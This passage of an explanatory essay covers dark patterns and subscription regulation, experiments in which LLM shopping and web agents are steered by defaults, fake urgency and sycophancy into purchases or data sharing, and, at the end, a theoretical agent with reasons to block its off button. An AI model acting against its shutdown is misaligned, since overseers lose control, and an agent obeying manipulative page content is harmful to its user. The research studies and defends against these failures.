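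Regulators could instead compare a design with a plain version, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did. Large websites routinely run such tests, so they may already have the data. A rise in sales would not prove manipulation, because useful information can also persuade people to buy. Asking customers a week later whether they would sign up if they did not already have the service would help separate those who were persuaded from those who were worn down. It can also be hard to decide which version counts as plain. In the organ-donation experiment described earlier, people given no default agreed to donate nearly as often as those who had to opt out.

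The result of any legal test also depends on whose behaviour counts. EU law generally asks whether a practice would distort the decisions of the average consumer. A mild design might pass that test and still sway many people with less education. The law considers a vulnerable group separately if a practice mainly affects that group and the business could have foreseen this, but a design that sways some people of every kind may not qualify. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes a broader test, under which a business would break the law by exploiting "digital asymmetry", roughly the advantage it has from designing the interface and knowing how users behave. That test would cover more mild designs, but honest businesses would find it harder to know whether they were complying.

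In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible when choosing settings for a video-streaming site. Several common designs, including preselected options and obstacles, still led many of them to give up personal information. Motivation was therefore not enough, contrary to sceptics who say that legal limits on these designs are unnecessary because people who care will protect themselves.

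### What businesses say, and what bans have achieved

Businesses argue that automatic renewal is convenient and prevents gaps in services that people rely on, such as insurance or virus protection. This is true for customers who want to continue. If a rule ended every subscription after a year, many of these customers would put off renewing and lose the service, as some subscribers probably did when banks replaced their cards.

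Retention offers can also help both sides. Suppose a subscription costs $15 a month, is worth $10 to Mara and costs the firm $2 to provide. If she tries to cancel and the firm offers it to her at $8, she gains $2 a month and the firm gains $6. A ban on such offers would prevent both gains. But the firm has no reason to offer $8 to customers who never try to leave, so they pay for the discounts given to those who do, as happens with insurance renewals. The FTC dropped a proposed limit on retention offers before adopting its 2024 rule, and is now asking about them again, according to Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026). The proposed European ban on repeatedly asking customers to reconsider seems a reasonable compromise, since it would still allow a firm to make one good offer.

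A third objection is that existing laws already cover the worst practices. The EU banned false claims that an offer is about to end long before the new proposal. Such claims may persist because the old laws are too vague, as the Commission believes, or because authorities seldom enforce them. If weak enforcement is the cause, a longer list of banned designs will not help much. The larger fines and the Commission's new powers may matter more than the list.

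Most estimates of what new rules would achieve are forecasts. The Commission expects its proposal to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU, including the value of their time. Past rules offer only rough guidance. ROSCA has required a simple way to cancel since 2010, and complaints to the FTC have still risen, but there is no comparison group to show whether they would have risen faster without the law.

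A field experiment gives a better idea of what changing the default would do. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain offered readers of a European newspaper trial subscriptions that either renewed automatically or ended by themselves. Automatic renewal kept more people subscribed just after the trial, but fewer readers accepted the trial, apparently because some knew they might forget to cancel. A firm that has to ask for agreement at the end of a trial would therefore lose the customers who forget to cancel, but could gain some who now turn down the trial.

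## Preselected options and dark patterns aimed at AI shopping and web agents

Mara could send a language-model agent to do her shopping. Such an agent, called a web agent or GUI (graphical user interface) agent, reads a page's code, a screenshot of the page, or both. It then chooses an action, such as a click, and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished. Along the way, it encounters the same pre-ticked boxes, pop-ups and labels that shops designed to influence human shoppers like Mara.

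### Groceries that the shop has preselected

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery store, adapting an earlier experiment with people. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. For a third of the agents, the shop had preselected one product in each pair. Another third saw a label marking one product in each pair as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The rest saw neither.

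The researchers promoted one set of products to half of the agents and the opposite set to the other half, so differences in the products' own appeal cancelled out. An agent that ignored the promotion should therefore pick the promoted product about half the time. They also turned step-by-step reasoning off for half of the agents and set it to high for the others.

| Share choosing the target product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
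|---|---|---|
| No promotion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Agents responded more strongly to the default than people did in the original experiment, but models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer affected its choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, kept the preselected product 100% of the time.

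These results show that a default can decide which of two similar products an agent chooses, but they don't show that an agent will keep a bad default. The instructions gave no budget and told agents only to choose their "preferred" product, so an agent with no reason to prefer either lost nothing by keeping the default. If a shop earns $2 on one carton of milk and $1 on the other, preselecting the first raises its average profit per carton from $1.50, when agents choose each equally often, to $1.92, when 92% keep the default. Mara is no worse off if the cartons are equally good and cost the same.

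Following the satisfaction label is even easier to defend, because a true rating is useful information. The rise from 96% to 98% may simply mean that agents that reason make more use of what they read. Relying on the label becomes a weakness when the shop can make up the rating.

### Accepting a default without looking

In an earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose among baskets of prizes in a game where poor choices earned fewer points. The models knew how many points each type of prize was worth, but had to spend points, usually 2, to see how many of that type a basket held. In half of the games, they could accept a default basket at the start, or decline it and play on as usual.

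People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time when the game offered it, and 51% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it every time, even when another basket was better. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start, unless the researchers had first shown it examples of people playing. It often chose the same basket later anyway.

Accepting the default worked well in this game, although the word "hypersensitive" suggests it was a mistake. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, and accepting it saved the points a player would have spent on looking. GPT-4o averaged 163 points a game without a default and 180 with one, compared with 161 and 175 for people. A player can't tell a good default from a bad one without spending points to look, so it was sensible to always accept. The same policy would work poorly against a seller who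 sets the default to whatever earns the seller the most.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which declined the default first, averaged 176 points in games with a default, only about four fewer than the models that always accepted. Refusing defaults and then comparing the options may therefore protect an agent against bad defaults with little loss, at least where comparing takes few resources.

Suggestions that came late in the game are better evidence of a weakness. After a player had picked a basket, the game sometimes suggested another. People switched 34% of the time, and most models switched more often, sometimes to a worse basket. Cherep and colleagues found that neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor showing them human games removed their sensitivity to such influences.

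### Why an agent keeps a default

An agent can keep a default without being loss averse. A model trained on human text may keep defaults because people usually do. It may treat a ticked box as the user's earlier decision, or as advice. It may also have been rewarded in training for finishing tasks, and so skip any click the task doesn't seem to need.

The grocery experiment can't separate these explanations, because keeping the preselected product saved the agent a click and is also what people tend to do. The prompt also told agents to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have made them more willing to defer to the shop.

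Deference explains why models in the basket game followed suggestions that came after they had already chosen a basket. Following one meant switching baskets, so neither a preference for the status quo nor a tendency to save steps explains it. Cherep and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to go along with what they are told.

Some evidence also suggests that agents keep defaults to save steps. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave six agents a page with a pre-ticked box that consented to sharing the user's information. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noticed the box in their written reasoning but left it ticked. One of them reasoned that it didn't need to interact with a box that was already checked. It may have been avoiding an extra click, or it may have considered the matter settled. Tang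 and colleagues warn that such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

Researchers could test whether an agent keeps defaults to save steps by requiring one click to keep the default and one click to change it. They could test whether the agent mistakes ticked boxes for the user's choices by telling it that the shop ticked them and that the user never saw the page. Imitation of people would be harder to isolate, because people would probably respond to both changes too.

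### The first proposal to arrive

Sellers can also gain by controlling which offer an agent sees first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents buy from agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer wants certain items and amenities, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and an order is worth nothing to her unless it provides all of them:

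customer's utility = value × fit − price

Bansal and colleagues told each agent to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. Instead, every model showed a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. They report that this bias gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

Suppose Mara would pay up to $40 for a dinner, and the three restaurants that meet her requirements charge $16, $20 and $24. An agent that compares all three pays $16, while one that takes the first proposal pays $20 on average if replies arrive in random order, and $24 if the most expensive restaurant always answers first. That restaurant would then gain more from investing in faster replies than from cutting its price. This differs from anchoring because the agent never judges the later prices.

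The agents did not have a hurried person's reason to take the first acceptable offer, because waiting did not reduce their customers' utility. But waiting meant checking for messages again, so this bias may also come partly from saving steps.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its results did not improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals. When the researchers supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

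Whoever runs the search therefore has a lot of influence over what agents buy. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting proposals for a fixed time and delivering them together in random order.

There is less evidence on how the order of products on a page affects agents. Halimeh and colleagues randomised the order so that it could not distort their results. Tang and colleagues observed that agents often took the first or cheapest option, and GPT-4o justified one purchase as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". A shop could exploit this by putting its most profitable product at the top. However, the observation comes from a handful of tasks and doesn't measure how much position matters.

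### Agents that meet dark patterns

In the grocery store, keeping the default did no clear harm. Other researchers have tested designs that work against what the user asked for, such as one that adds a warranty to the basket. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They ran six web agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 pairings of a task with a single dark pattern. On average, the agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time.

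| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Avoided it and finished the task | Avoided it but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% | 38% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The average rate at which agents fall for dark patterns makes them look safer than they are. Agent-E fell for few dark patterns but also failed most of its tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such failures by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before it reached the step where the dark pattern would have harmed the user. Each agent finished its task and avoided the dark pattern at most 22% of the time.

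Some designs that failed alone worked in combination. A pop-up meant to shame the user into accepting did not work on Skyvern by itself, but when two other obstructive designs were also active, all three worked. Real websites often combine several dark patterns, so testing them one at a time may understate the risk.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 600 tasks with dark patterns on purpose-built websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. They also made a version of each purpose-built task without the dark pattern. Agents succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in these versions and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns clearly caused the failures in the versions that had them.

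Without a warning, the six agents fell for 60% to 79% of the dark patterns on the purpose-built sites and 55% to 71% of those on the real sites. The 200 people who tried the tasks, also without a warning, fell for 31% and 33% respectively. The researchers had used AI models to create the purpose-built sites. This might have made the sites unusually hard for agents, but the similar results on real sites suggest that it had little effect.

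People and agents were vulnerable to different tactics. False or misleading claims about what other customers were doing worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. Obstacles that made the user's preferred option harder to reach worked on people 44% of the time and on agents at least 86% of the time. The gap was smallest for costs or products added without asking, which worked on people 55% of the time and on the best agent 50% of the time.

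All six agents that Tang and colleagues tested avoided misleading claims about other customers, which seems to contradict the first of these results. But they tested each design on only one page, and an agent that takes the first reasonably priced item will ignore a popularity badge on some other item by chance. The agents also rarely showed any sign of recognising the designs they avoided.

### Do more capable models resist better?

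Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable to dark patterns. Agents fell for dark patterns 38.5% of the time with the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL and 73.7% with the largest. When the reasoning limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash was raised from 256 to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words), its rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3.

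Part of the increase probably has a simpler cause. Like Agent-E, the smallest Qwen model and Gemini with little reasoning may have avoided some dark patterns because they accomplished so little. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither reached the goal nor fell for the trick. Gemini with little reasoning did neither in at least 46% of its attempts. The largest Qwen model was tricked more often, but it also completed 38.6% of its tasks.

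Still, reasoning can do harm directly. In one task, Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy a particular model before stock ran out. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later took the message as a sign that the product was worthwhile, and bought it.

This may help reconcile the result with the grocery experiment, where reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. An agent that reasons longer may be less likely to keep the default and more likely to rely on the page's claims. Whether that helps the user depends on whether the claims are true.

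An agent's vulnerability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Ersoy and colleagues tested three models in three agents, and GPT-4o had the highest vulnerability rate of all in Skyvern and the lowest in Agent-E. The software controls what part of a page reaches the model and how the model receives its instructions, so a user can't judge an agent's safety from its model alone.

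### Warnings, second models and human supervisors

Telling an agent about dark patterns helps a little. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid such designs. This reduced the rate at which dark patterns worked by 12% on average, though GPT-4o's rate fell further, from 78.5% to 59.6%. Ersoy and colleagues tried increasingly detailed warnings in two scenarios. Even when the warning named the trick and explained how to avoid it, agents fell for it 43% of the time. Users could rarely give such a warning, because they would have to know about the trick before their agent did.

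A second model can inspect each page and point out anything suspicious to the agent. Cuvin and colleagues found that this reduced the rate by 28.6% on average and raised task success from 23.4% to 58.3%. It worked best against false urgency and claims about other customers, which are easy to see, but did worse than the simple warning against misleading wording and layout. Some agents recognised a trick and still chose wrongly. One identified a confusing double negative as deceptive, concluded that it should not share the user's data, and then picked the answer that shared it.

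A fixed rule might work better against preselected extras than improving the agent's judgement. Before paying, the agent could remove everything the user did not ask for, much as an automatic profit check can stop a negotiating agent from signing a bad contract. Halimeh and colleagues propose a similar final check against the user's stated criteria. They also suggest that websites label defaults and popularity badges in machine-readable form so that agents can discount them. Honest shops might do this, but a shop that relies on dark patterns has little reason to unless the law requires it.

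Agents can also ask the user for confirmation. In the test by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, both commercial products built to control computers, did so when faced with a harmful default. All four agents built on general-purpose models left the default in place.

To see how well people supervise an agent, Tang and colleagues had 22 participants do eight tasks themselves and watch recordings of Operator doing eight others. While watching, participants could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved of the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

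| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure or communication | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

When Operator worked without a supervisor, it stopped to ask about these five designs and avoided the other 11 by itself. Supervisors also avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time. They did worst on the five where the agent needed their help, and three quarters of them went along with the unnecessary registration.

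Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. With about 11 people per design in each condition, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Supervisors also often avoided a trick by abandoning the task at the first surprise, which protected the user but didn't get her what she wanted.

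People noticed slightly fewer dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone. Many considered only the item the agent had picked. Several also found it tiring to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time. Tang and colleagues recommend that an agent asking for confirmation show what it checked, which options it considered and what looked suspicious. A user can decide better if the agent says "the shop added this $20 warranty" than if it only asks "place order?"

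### Who pays when an agent is misled

Suppose Mara's agent leaves that warranty in her basket and pays for it. She could blame the shop that added it, the company that built the agent or the business that offered her the agent. Tang and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which none of these parties reliably takes responsibility for the mistake and the user bears the loss. They argue that current rules, which cover the deception of people, offer little precedent for cases where an agent is deceived. They want the law to settle in advance whether developers, the businesses that deploy agents, or both are liable.

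A court might well apply the existing European right to a refund for pre-ticked extras when Mara's agent left the box ticked, but she is even less likely to notice the charge if she never saw the page. The EU's average-consumer test may suit agents less well, because a design that misleads most agents but few people might pass it.

The purchase confirmations in the proposed Digital Fairness Act could even weaken her claim. If she approves the basket without noticing the warranty, the shop and the developer can both argue that she agreed to it.

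## Agents with incomplete preferences that keep the status quo

An AI shopping agent may keep a preselected product to save a click. A designer could also build in this habit by telling an agent to keep what it has whenever it can't rank the options. This rule protects the agent from some sellers but exposes it to anyone who can change what it has.

### Two scores and no exchange rate

Suppose an agent manages Mara's phone contract. She has told it that she cares about coverage and privacy, but not how much of one she would give up for the other. It scores five plans.

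| Plan | Coverage | Privacy | Better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | None |
| A-minus | 3 | 2 | S |
| A | 4 | 2 | A-minus, S |
| A-plus | 5 | 2 | A, A-minus, S |
| B | 2 | 4 | S |

The agent strictly prefers one plan to another if the first scores at least as high on both criteria and higher on at least one. It therefore can't rank B against any of the three A plans. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equal in value.

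This is different from a tie. If A and B were exactly equal in value, any improvement to A would make it better than B. But A-plus improves on A and the agent still can't rank it against B. Michael Mandler, in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (2025), imagines two people choosing a film, each of whom says "You should choose since I am indifferent." Exact ties should be very rare, yet conversations like this are common, so he concludes that such people often can't rank the films at all. (Some of them may just be polite.)

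In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie trace incomplete preferences to two main sources. A person's values may be imprecise, as when she can't narrow down what a mug is worth to her beyond somewhere between $5 and $10. Her values may also conflict, as they did for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis.

### Leaving only for something better

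Under the status-quo rule, an agent leaves its present option only for one it strictly prefers. Economists often credit the rule to Truman Bewley. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes his version as one in which the agent has a default and chooses an alternative if and only if it prefers that alternative. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, the option a person has restricts what she can choose, which leads to the same behaviour if the restriction leaves only options that are better than the one she has. Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain both why people keep the status quo and why they put off choosing.

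John Wentworth describes the rule as a committee in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In Mara's case, one member would care only about coverage and the other only about privacy, and either could veto a change. He shows that committees like this can represent any preferences that don't go in circles.

Unless it prefers an alternative, the agent keeps the default in Bewley's version and whatever it currently has in Wentworth's. These are usually the same, but a seller who can make them differ can exploit the difference.

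### Four things a seller can try

**A swap and a swap back.** The agent has plan A. The operator offers to swap it for B, and intends to offer A-minus for B afterwards. An agent that accepts any swap it doesn't object to would take both offers, end up with less coverage and get nothing in return, as Mara did when she accepted the calls plan and then 18 gigabytes. An agent with the status-quo rule refuses B and keeps A, so this money pump fails.

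Now the operator offers A-plus, but only to customers who already have B. The agent has no ranking between B and its current plan, so it again refuses B and never gets A-plus. It keeps what it had but misses a free upgrade.

Suppose the agent starts with S, and the operator will offer A and B, one after the other. Both are better than S, so the agent accepts whichever comes first and then refuses the other. If the operator earns more from B, it offers B first. This alone doesn't count as exploitation under the definition used here, because the agent doesn't rank B below A. But the agent can still give up a lot. Suppose A scores 4 on coverage and 2 on privacy, and the operator first offers a plan that scores 2 on coverage and 2.1 on privacy. The agent takes that plan and then refuses A because A scores lower on privacy. It has given up two points of coverage for a tenth of a point of privacy,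 and because it can't rank the two plans, it has no basis for calling that a mistake.

The shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market also favoured the first proposal they received, but they did so even when they could have ranked the later ones.

**A changed default.** The agent has A, and the operator writes that it will move the contract to B next month unless the agent asks to keep A. An agent that follows Bewley's version treats B as the default. It doesn't strictly prefer A to B, so it doesn't reply. The operator then closes A to anyone who has left it, and writes that it will move the contract to A-minus unless the agent asks to keep B. The agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A-minus either, so again it doesn't reply.

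The agent now has A-minus, although it could have kept A with a single reply. It followed its rule throughout and still took a sure loss. The example follows from the definitions and does not come from an experiment or a published theorem.

An agent that protects its current plan would have replied to the first letter and kept A. But if the operator moves the contract first and lets customers move back later, B is the current plan by the time the agent can respond, and both versions of the rule fail.

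The loss can be far larger than one point of coverage. From A, which scores 4 and 2, the operator could move the agent to a plan that scores 0 and 2.1, and then to one that scores 0.1 and 0. The agent wouldn't object to either change, because each new plan is slightly better on one criterion. The operator must close plan A along the way, or the agent would go back to it. A law that let customers return to their old plan would stop this tactic without requiring anyone to know how the agent decides.

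### Remembering and looking ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse. When the operator sets the default to A-minus, the agent remembers that it could have kept A. A-minus is worse than A, so it asks to keep B. For this to work, the agent has to count its silence after the first letter as turning A down, because it never refused A explicitly.

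Memory doesn't help the agent get from A to A-plus, because the agent has to accept B first. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, which adds foresight, the agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence would leave it at least as well off on every criterion and better off on one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the agent knows it can trade B for A-plus, it rules out keeping A, accepts B, and ends up with either B or A-plus.

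| What the seller does | Status-quo rule | Status-quo rule with memory | Caprice Rule with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers B for A, then A-minus for B | A | A | A or B |
| Offers A-plus only to holders of B | A | A | B or A-plus |
| Offers A and then B to a holder of S | A | A | A or B |
| Sets the default to B, closes A, sets the default to A-minus | A-minus | B | A or B |

The Caprice Rule avoids every loss in the table, but its arbitrary choices let an operator steer the agent. Suppose the agent has A, doesn't foresee further offers, and tosses a coin each time someone offers B. An operator that wants the agent to have B can repeat the offer until the agent accepts, then stop. The chance that the agent has accepted is 50% after one offer and 97% after five. The agent loses nothing by its own ranking, but the operator again controls the outcome, as it did when it chose the order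 of offers.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves what it achieves. The agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available one, and every plan it values the same as a discarded one. It then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than another plan available earlier, so it has to remember its earlier options. In Mara's example, where exact ties don't arise, the rule allows the same outcomes as the Caprice Rule.

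Petersen distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if they never even permit it to take a sure loss or miss a sure gain. Even a short-sighted agent can be unexploitable when nothing is uncertain, because only a cycle of strict preferences could compel it to take a sure loss. But the changed default doesn't rely on any strict preference, so proving that an agent is unexploitable doesn't show that it is safe from this tactic.

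Dynamic Strong Maximality meets the stronger standard. When nothing is uncertain, an agent that follows it, looks ahead and makes a new plan at each step never ends up with something worse than what it had at the start. With uncertainty, Petersen proves a corresponding result if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A seller who predicts the agent's next move before deciding what to offer would break that condition. The guarantee can still hold, because Petersen doesn't need the condition if the agent works backwards from the final choice.

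### Is it rational to choose arbitrarily?

Mandler thinks that a person who can't rank her options should often keep the status quo, though economists usually treat status quo bias as a mistake. He warns that people who switch arbitrarily between unranked options endanger the goals they can identify, such as having more money, and that the simplest way to protect those goals is to refuse such switches.

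His argument also gives another explanation of the endowment effect. The mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10, so an owner who follows the status-quo rule sells it only above $10, and a buyer who follows the rule pays only below $5. Their prices differ by a factor of two even though neither weighs losses more heavily than gains.

In *Choices without preferences* (2025), Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie distinguish two stages of choice: evaluating the options, and implementing a choice when the evaluation is inconclusive. They argue that the endowment effect comes mainly from caution at the second stage. In a study with 470 students, they asked for hypothetical cutoff prices for a mug in four ways.

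| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| You own the mug. Above what price would you sell it? | $11.23 |
| You could buy the mug. Below what price would you buy it? | $7.02 |
| You can have the mug or cash. Above what amount would you take the cash? | $9.50 |
| You can have the mug or cash. Below what amount would you take the mug? | $7.36 |

The last two groups owned nothing and faced the same choice, so their answers should have matched if they measured gains and losses from what they had. The answers differed by $2.14, about half of the $4.21 gap between sellers and buyers. Sher and colleagues think people who are unsure of a value avoid committing to whichever act is named in the question. The wording may have encouraged this, since everyone was told that very large and very small amounts were easy to judge and then asked for an exact cutoff. Loss aversion could still be a cause of the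 rest of the gap.

Sher and colleagues also tested ways of choosing between unranked options. Each simulated agent held two goods, scored on two attributes as in Mara's example, and received 50 random offers to replace one of them. Some agents chose at random whenever they had no preference. Others followed the status-quo rule. A third group started by choosing at random, but treated each choice as a precedent and followed its implications from then on.

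In a million simulated runs, the status-quo agents never did definitely better than agents that followed precedents, and did definitely worse in only 0.34% of runs. Agents that chose at random often did worse than either. When agents had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, the status-quo agents sometimes did better than the precedent-followers, and at 10% their advantage was much larger. The status-quo rule needs no memory, so it is a robust choice for a forgetful agent.

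These results suggest that the missed upgrade is a minor problem when offers arrive at random. But the status-quo rule is weakest when a seller chooses the offers or when someone can change what an agent holds without its consent, and the simulation included neither situation.

Following precedent would help an agent in those situations. If it has once kept A when offered B, it will refuse B however often the operator repeats the offer. If it has chosen B over A, it must also choose B over A-minus, which is worse than A. But each precedent fills a gap in its preferences, so after enough choices it will behave as though it could rank all its options.

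### The case for filling the gaps in advance

Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them immediately. Wentworth had earlier held that nothing was wrong with the status-quo rule. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sets out the disagreement that led him to change his mind. One speaker says that competition punishes systems that others can pump for resources, but does not similarly discourage preferences that depend on a system's history. The other replies that systems with such preferences pass up free gains, which a capable system would not do.

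Wentworth and Lorell describe two friends sharing a pizza, either of whom can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and the other a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so if they have mushroom, they can't get to pepperoni through anchovy. Both would do better if they agreed in advance to give up those vetoes.

The same argument applies to Mara's agent. Suppose it is equally likely to start with A or B, and the operator will make it a single offer, which is B if it has A and A-plus if it has B. Under the status-quo rule, it refuses either offer, so it ends up with A half the time and B half the time. If it commits in advance to accepting, it ends up with B half the time and A-plus the other half. Committing therefore leaves the chance of B unchanged and replaces A with A-plus.

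If one offer is more common than the other, the agent can balance them by randomly turning down some of the more common offers. Suppose it is offered B only half the time when it has A, but is always offered A-plus when it has B. It should then accept A-plus half the time. It ends up with A in 25% of cases, B in 50% and A-plus in 25%, which again improves on the original odds without changing the chance of B.

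An agent that commits to accepting both offers acts as though it ranked A-plus above B and B above A. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent can avoid missing such gains only by acting as though it had a complete ranking. A complete ranking would also protect the agent from the changed default. If the agent ranked A above B, it would answer the operator's first letter. If it ranked B at least as high as A, it would have to rank B above A-minus, so it would answer the second.

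They acknowledge that the argument oddly requires the agent to be short-sighted when it trades, since it refuses B without considering where B might lead, but far-sighted when it makes its commitment. They suggest that a designer or a training process might make the far-sighted commitment instead.

Thornley objects that an agent following the Caprice Rule doesn't need such a commitment. If it can foresee the offers, it already avoids any plan that would miss a gain. If it can't foresee them, it won't know what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences, much as someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket has no reason to regret her attitude to lotteries. A far-sighted designer could still complete the agent's preferences, but could also decide to leave them incomplete.

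Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain swap as a gamble. Suppose the agent has A and judges gambles by their average score on each criterion. If swapping to B leads to an offer of A-plus with probability q, and the agent would accept it, the swap averages 2 + 3q on coverage and 4 − 2q on privacy. The swap is better than A if q is at least two thirds. Below that, the agent can't rank the swap against A, so neither swapping nor keeping A is a mistake by the agent's own standard.

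Thornley points out that one possible objection to keeping A relies on a standard that leads the agent in a circle. A critic might say that keeping A is foolish even when q is one half, because giving it up offers an even chance of A-plus, which is better than A, or B, which is no worse. Three tickets whose prizes depend on which of three equally likely numbers comes up illustrate the problem with this standard.

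| Number drawn | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-plus | A | B |
| 2 | B | A-plus | A |
| 3 | A | B | A-plus |

If the number is 1, ticket 1 gives a better plan than ticket 2. Otherwise the two plans are unranked, so ticket 1 is better by the critic's standard. In the same way, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3, and ticket 3 is better than ticket 1. An agent that used this standard would therefore pay to swap tickets forever, even though all three offer the same plans with the same odds.

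A designer who wants to fill a gap in the agent's preferences also needs to know something about future offers. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. It is equally likely that only B leads to A-plus, an improved version of A, or that only A leads to an improved version of B. Whichever option the designer tells the agent to choose, the agent misses an improvement half the time, as it would if it tossed a coin.

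Thornley shows that incomplete preferences don't have to leave an agent worse off by its own standard. This is less reassuring when the agent deals with a seller, because the seller knows which offers are coming and the agent doesn't. Filling the gaps in its preferences would protect the agent better, but it would then be deciding for Mara how much privacy her coverage is worth, which she never told it.

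### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley proposes keeping an AI agent's preferences incomplete to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that works competently but lets people switch it off.

Suppose an agent writes reports, and will finish 10 if its developers shut it down today or 100 if they let it run until Friday. If the developers made it value these outcomes equally, it would prefer finishing 101 reports by Friday to being shut down today, so if it found a way to write one more, it would have a reason to block the off button. If it expected to finish only 99, it would have a reason to press the button itself.

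Under Thornley's proposal, the agent has no preference between being shut down at different times, however many reports it would finish. If it will be shut down on Friday either way, it still prefers finishing 101 reports to finishing 100, so it has a reason to work well. But it doesn't prefer either outcome to being shut down today, so it can refuse to use any resources to influence when the shutdown button is pressed.

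The missing preference allows the agent to leave the button alone but doesn't require it to. If blocking the button had no downside, an agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked outcomes might block it. An agent that followed the status-quo rule would leave the button alone, because it would keep the default unless it strictly preferred something else.

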